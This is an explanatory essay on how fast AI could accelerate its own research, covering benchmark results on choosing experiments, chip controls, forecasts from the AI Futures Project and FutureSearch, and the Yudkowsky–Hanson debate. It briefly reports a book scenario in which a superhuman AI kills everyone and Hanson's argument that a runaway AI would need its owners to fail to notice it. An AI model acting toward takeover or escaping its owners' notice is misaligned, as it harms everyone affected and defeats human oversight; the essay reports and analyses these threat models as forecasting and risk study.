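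A short delay matters more now, even if rivals keep up. TasteVal's best models used to double in efficiency at choosing experiments every 14 months, so a company three months behind the leader would have been about 14% less efficient. At the recent rate, it would be half as efficient. This makes the competition more local in one sense, although the rival would reach the leader's current level three months later.

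AI methods have spread quickly between companies in the past. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025, four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability. DeepSeek also published an account of R1's training and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run it.

But open-weight developers have not caught up with the leaders. Jaffe and Sherburn tested three models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai, Chinese companies that have published the weights of many of their models. None was at the frontier when it came out. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A rival can copy a published method in months, but it still needs chips to run experiments and agents.

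In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If a thousand researchers each used that much for 250 working days, the bill would be $600 million a year, not counting the chips for training and experiments. Chip controls therefore limit how fast a company can use its models to build better ones, even if it knows what its competitors know.

Secrecy slows the spread of methods too. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But theft might undo this secrecy. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the weights.

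The leading companies also depend on the rest of the economy for money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and noted that revenue pays for more computing power. At those rates, a company with a fifth of its rival's revenue would catch up in less than two years. A lead in revenue therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will stay ahead, and no company can yet run this research loop without customers, investors and chip makers.

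### Forecasts that disagree

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, makes the best-known forecasts of a fast takeoff. It forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

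Lifland and colleagues based their forecast on several methods. A straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing research gives the second half of 2027. An exponential projection of how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their main model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories in which AI has sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, the figure they derive from METR. That date moves later if they also assume that the speed-up was only 1.2 times in May, because the model then predicts slower growth.

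The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for caution in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In August 2026 even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. A model that was so wrong about the recent past may be wrong about the next year too, and much of the revision depends on METR's estimate, which outsiders cannot check.

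FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that worked on the timeline for *AI 2027*, predicted from the start that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. Six months later it defended a "Not-So-Fast Thesis" and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described the remaining bottleneck for agents as "Actually making it work." This was before the acceleration of 2026. The evidence since then favors the AI Futures Project on research inside AI companies, but the gap between code and releases is the kind of obstacle FutureSearch expected.

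TasteVal gives an intermediate date for superintelligence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's earlier model, the median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better choice of experiments would be enough for a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They called these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because the calculation assumes that skill at their small tasks grows as fast as skill at real research.

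Cotra found that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is much slower than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, and close to the "few years at most" that Hanson gave for the next jump in growth. But Hanson was describing the whole economy, and these forecasts are about a few companies.

### What the two men expected, and what they say now

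Today's AI companies look little like the small project Yudkowsky described in 2008. OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands of employees, and their models were useful long before they could do research. But the companies do have the kind of loop he stressed, in which AI models help design their successors. They also keep important results and some of their best models private, as he expected.

The record supports Hanson on the gradual build-up, the number of competitors and the spread of published methods. It supports him less well on the concentration of the work, because a handful of companies train the leading models and do most of this research with models that nobody else can use.

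Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw companies spending billions of dollars on chips to train one general model from text and then putting thousands of copies of it to work. Hanson came closer with his emulations, which a single team with enough computers could also copy in large numbers.

Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic and less attached to the details of his 2008 argument. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone, and that this outcome is much easier to predict than the path to it. The fictional AI in their main scenario starts on about 200,000 chips in a large company, not in a small laboratory.

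Their proposals also reflect the change. They want an international treaty to supervise large collections of advanced chips, which makes sense only if dangerous AI needs a great deal of computing power. They would also ban research into more efficient methods, because a better algorithm could let someone build such an AI with fewer chips. Yudkowsky therefore still worries that a single insight could matter enormously.

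Hanson was still unconvinced in March 2023, when he wrote a post called "AI Risk, Again". He argued that a local foom requires many unlikely things to happen together. A small group's AI would have to find a way of improving itself that was far better than everyone else's methods. The method would have to work on a very wide range of tasks and keep working through many orders of magnitude, and the AI's owners would have to fail to notice or respond in time.

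Evidence from 2026 bears on several items in this list. Anthropic and OpenAI have noticed their acceleration, since they measure it and publish some of the results, and neither is known to have a far better method than the other. But their agents already work on a wide range of research tasks, and outsiders learned how much Anthropic had accelerated only because it gave METR access. Nobody has shown that the gains will last through many orders of magnitude. By the measure METR used, a year at twice the old pace adds one extra year of progress.
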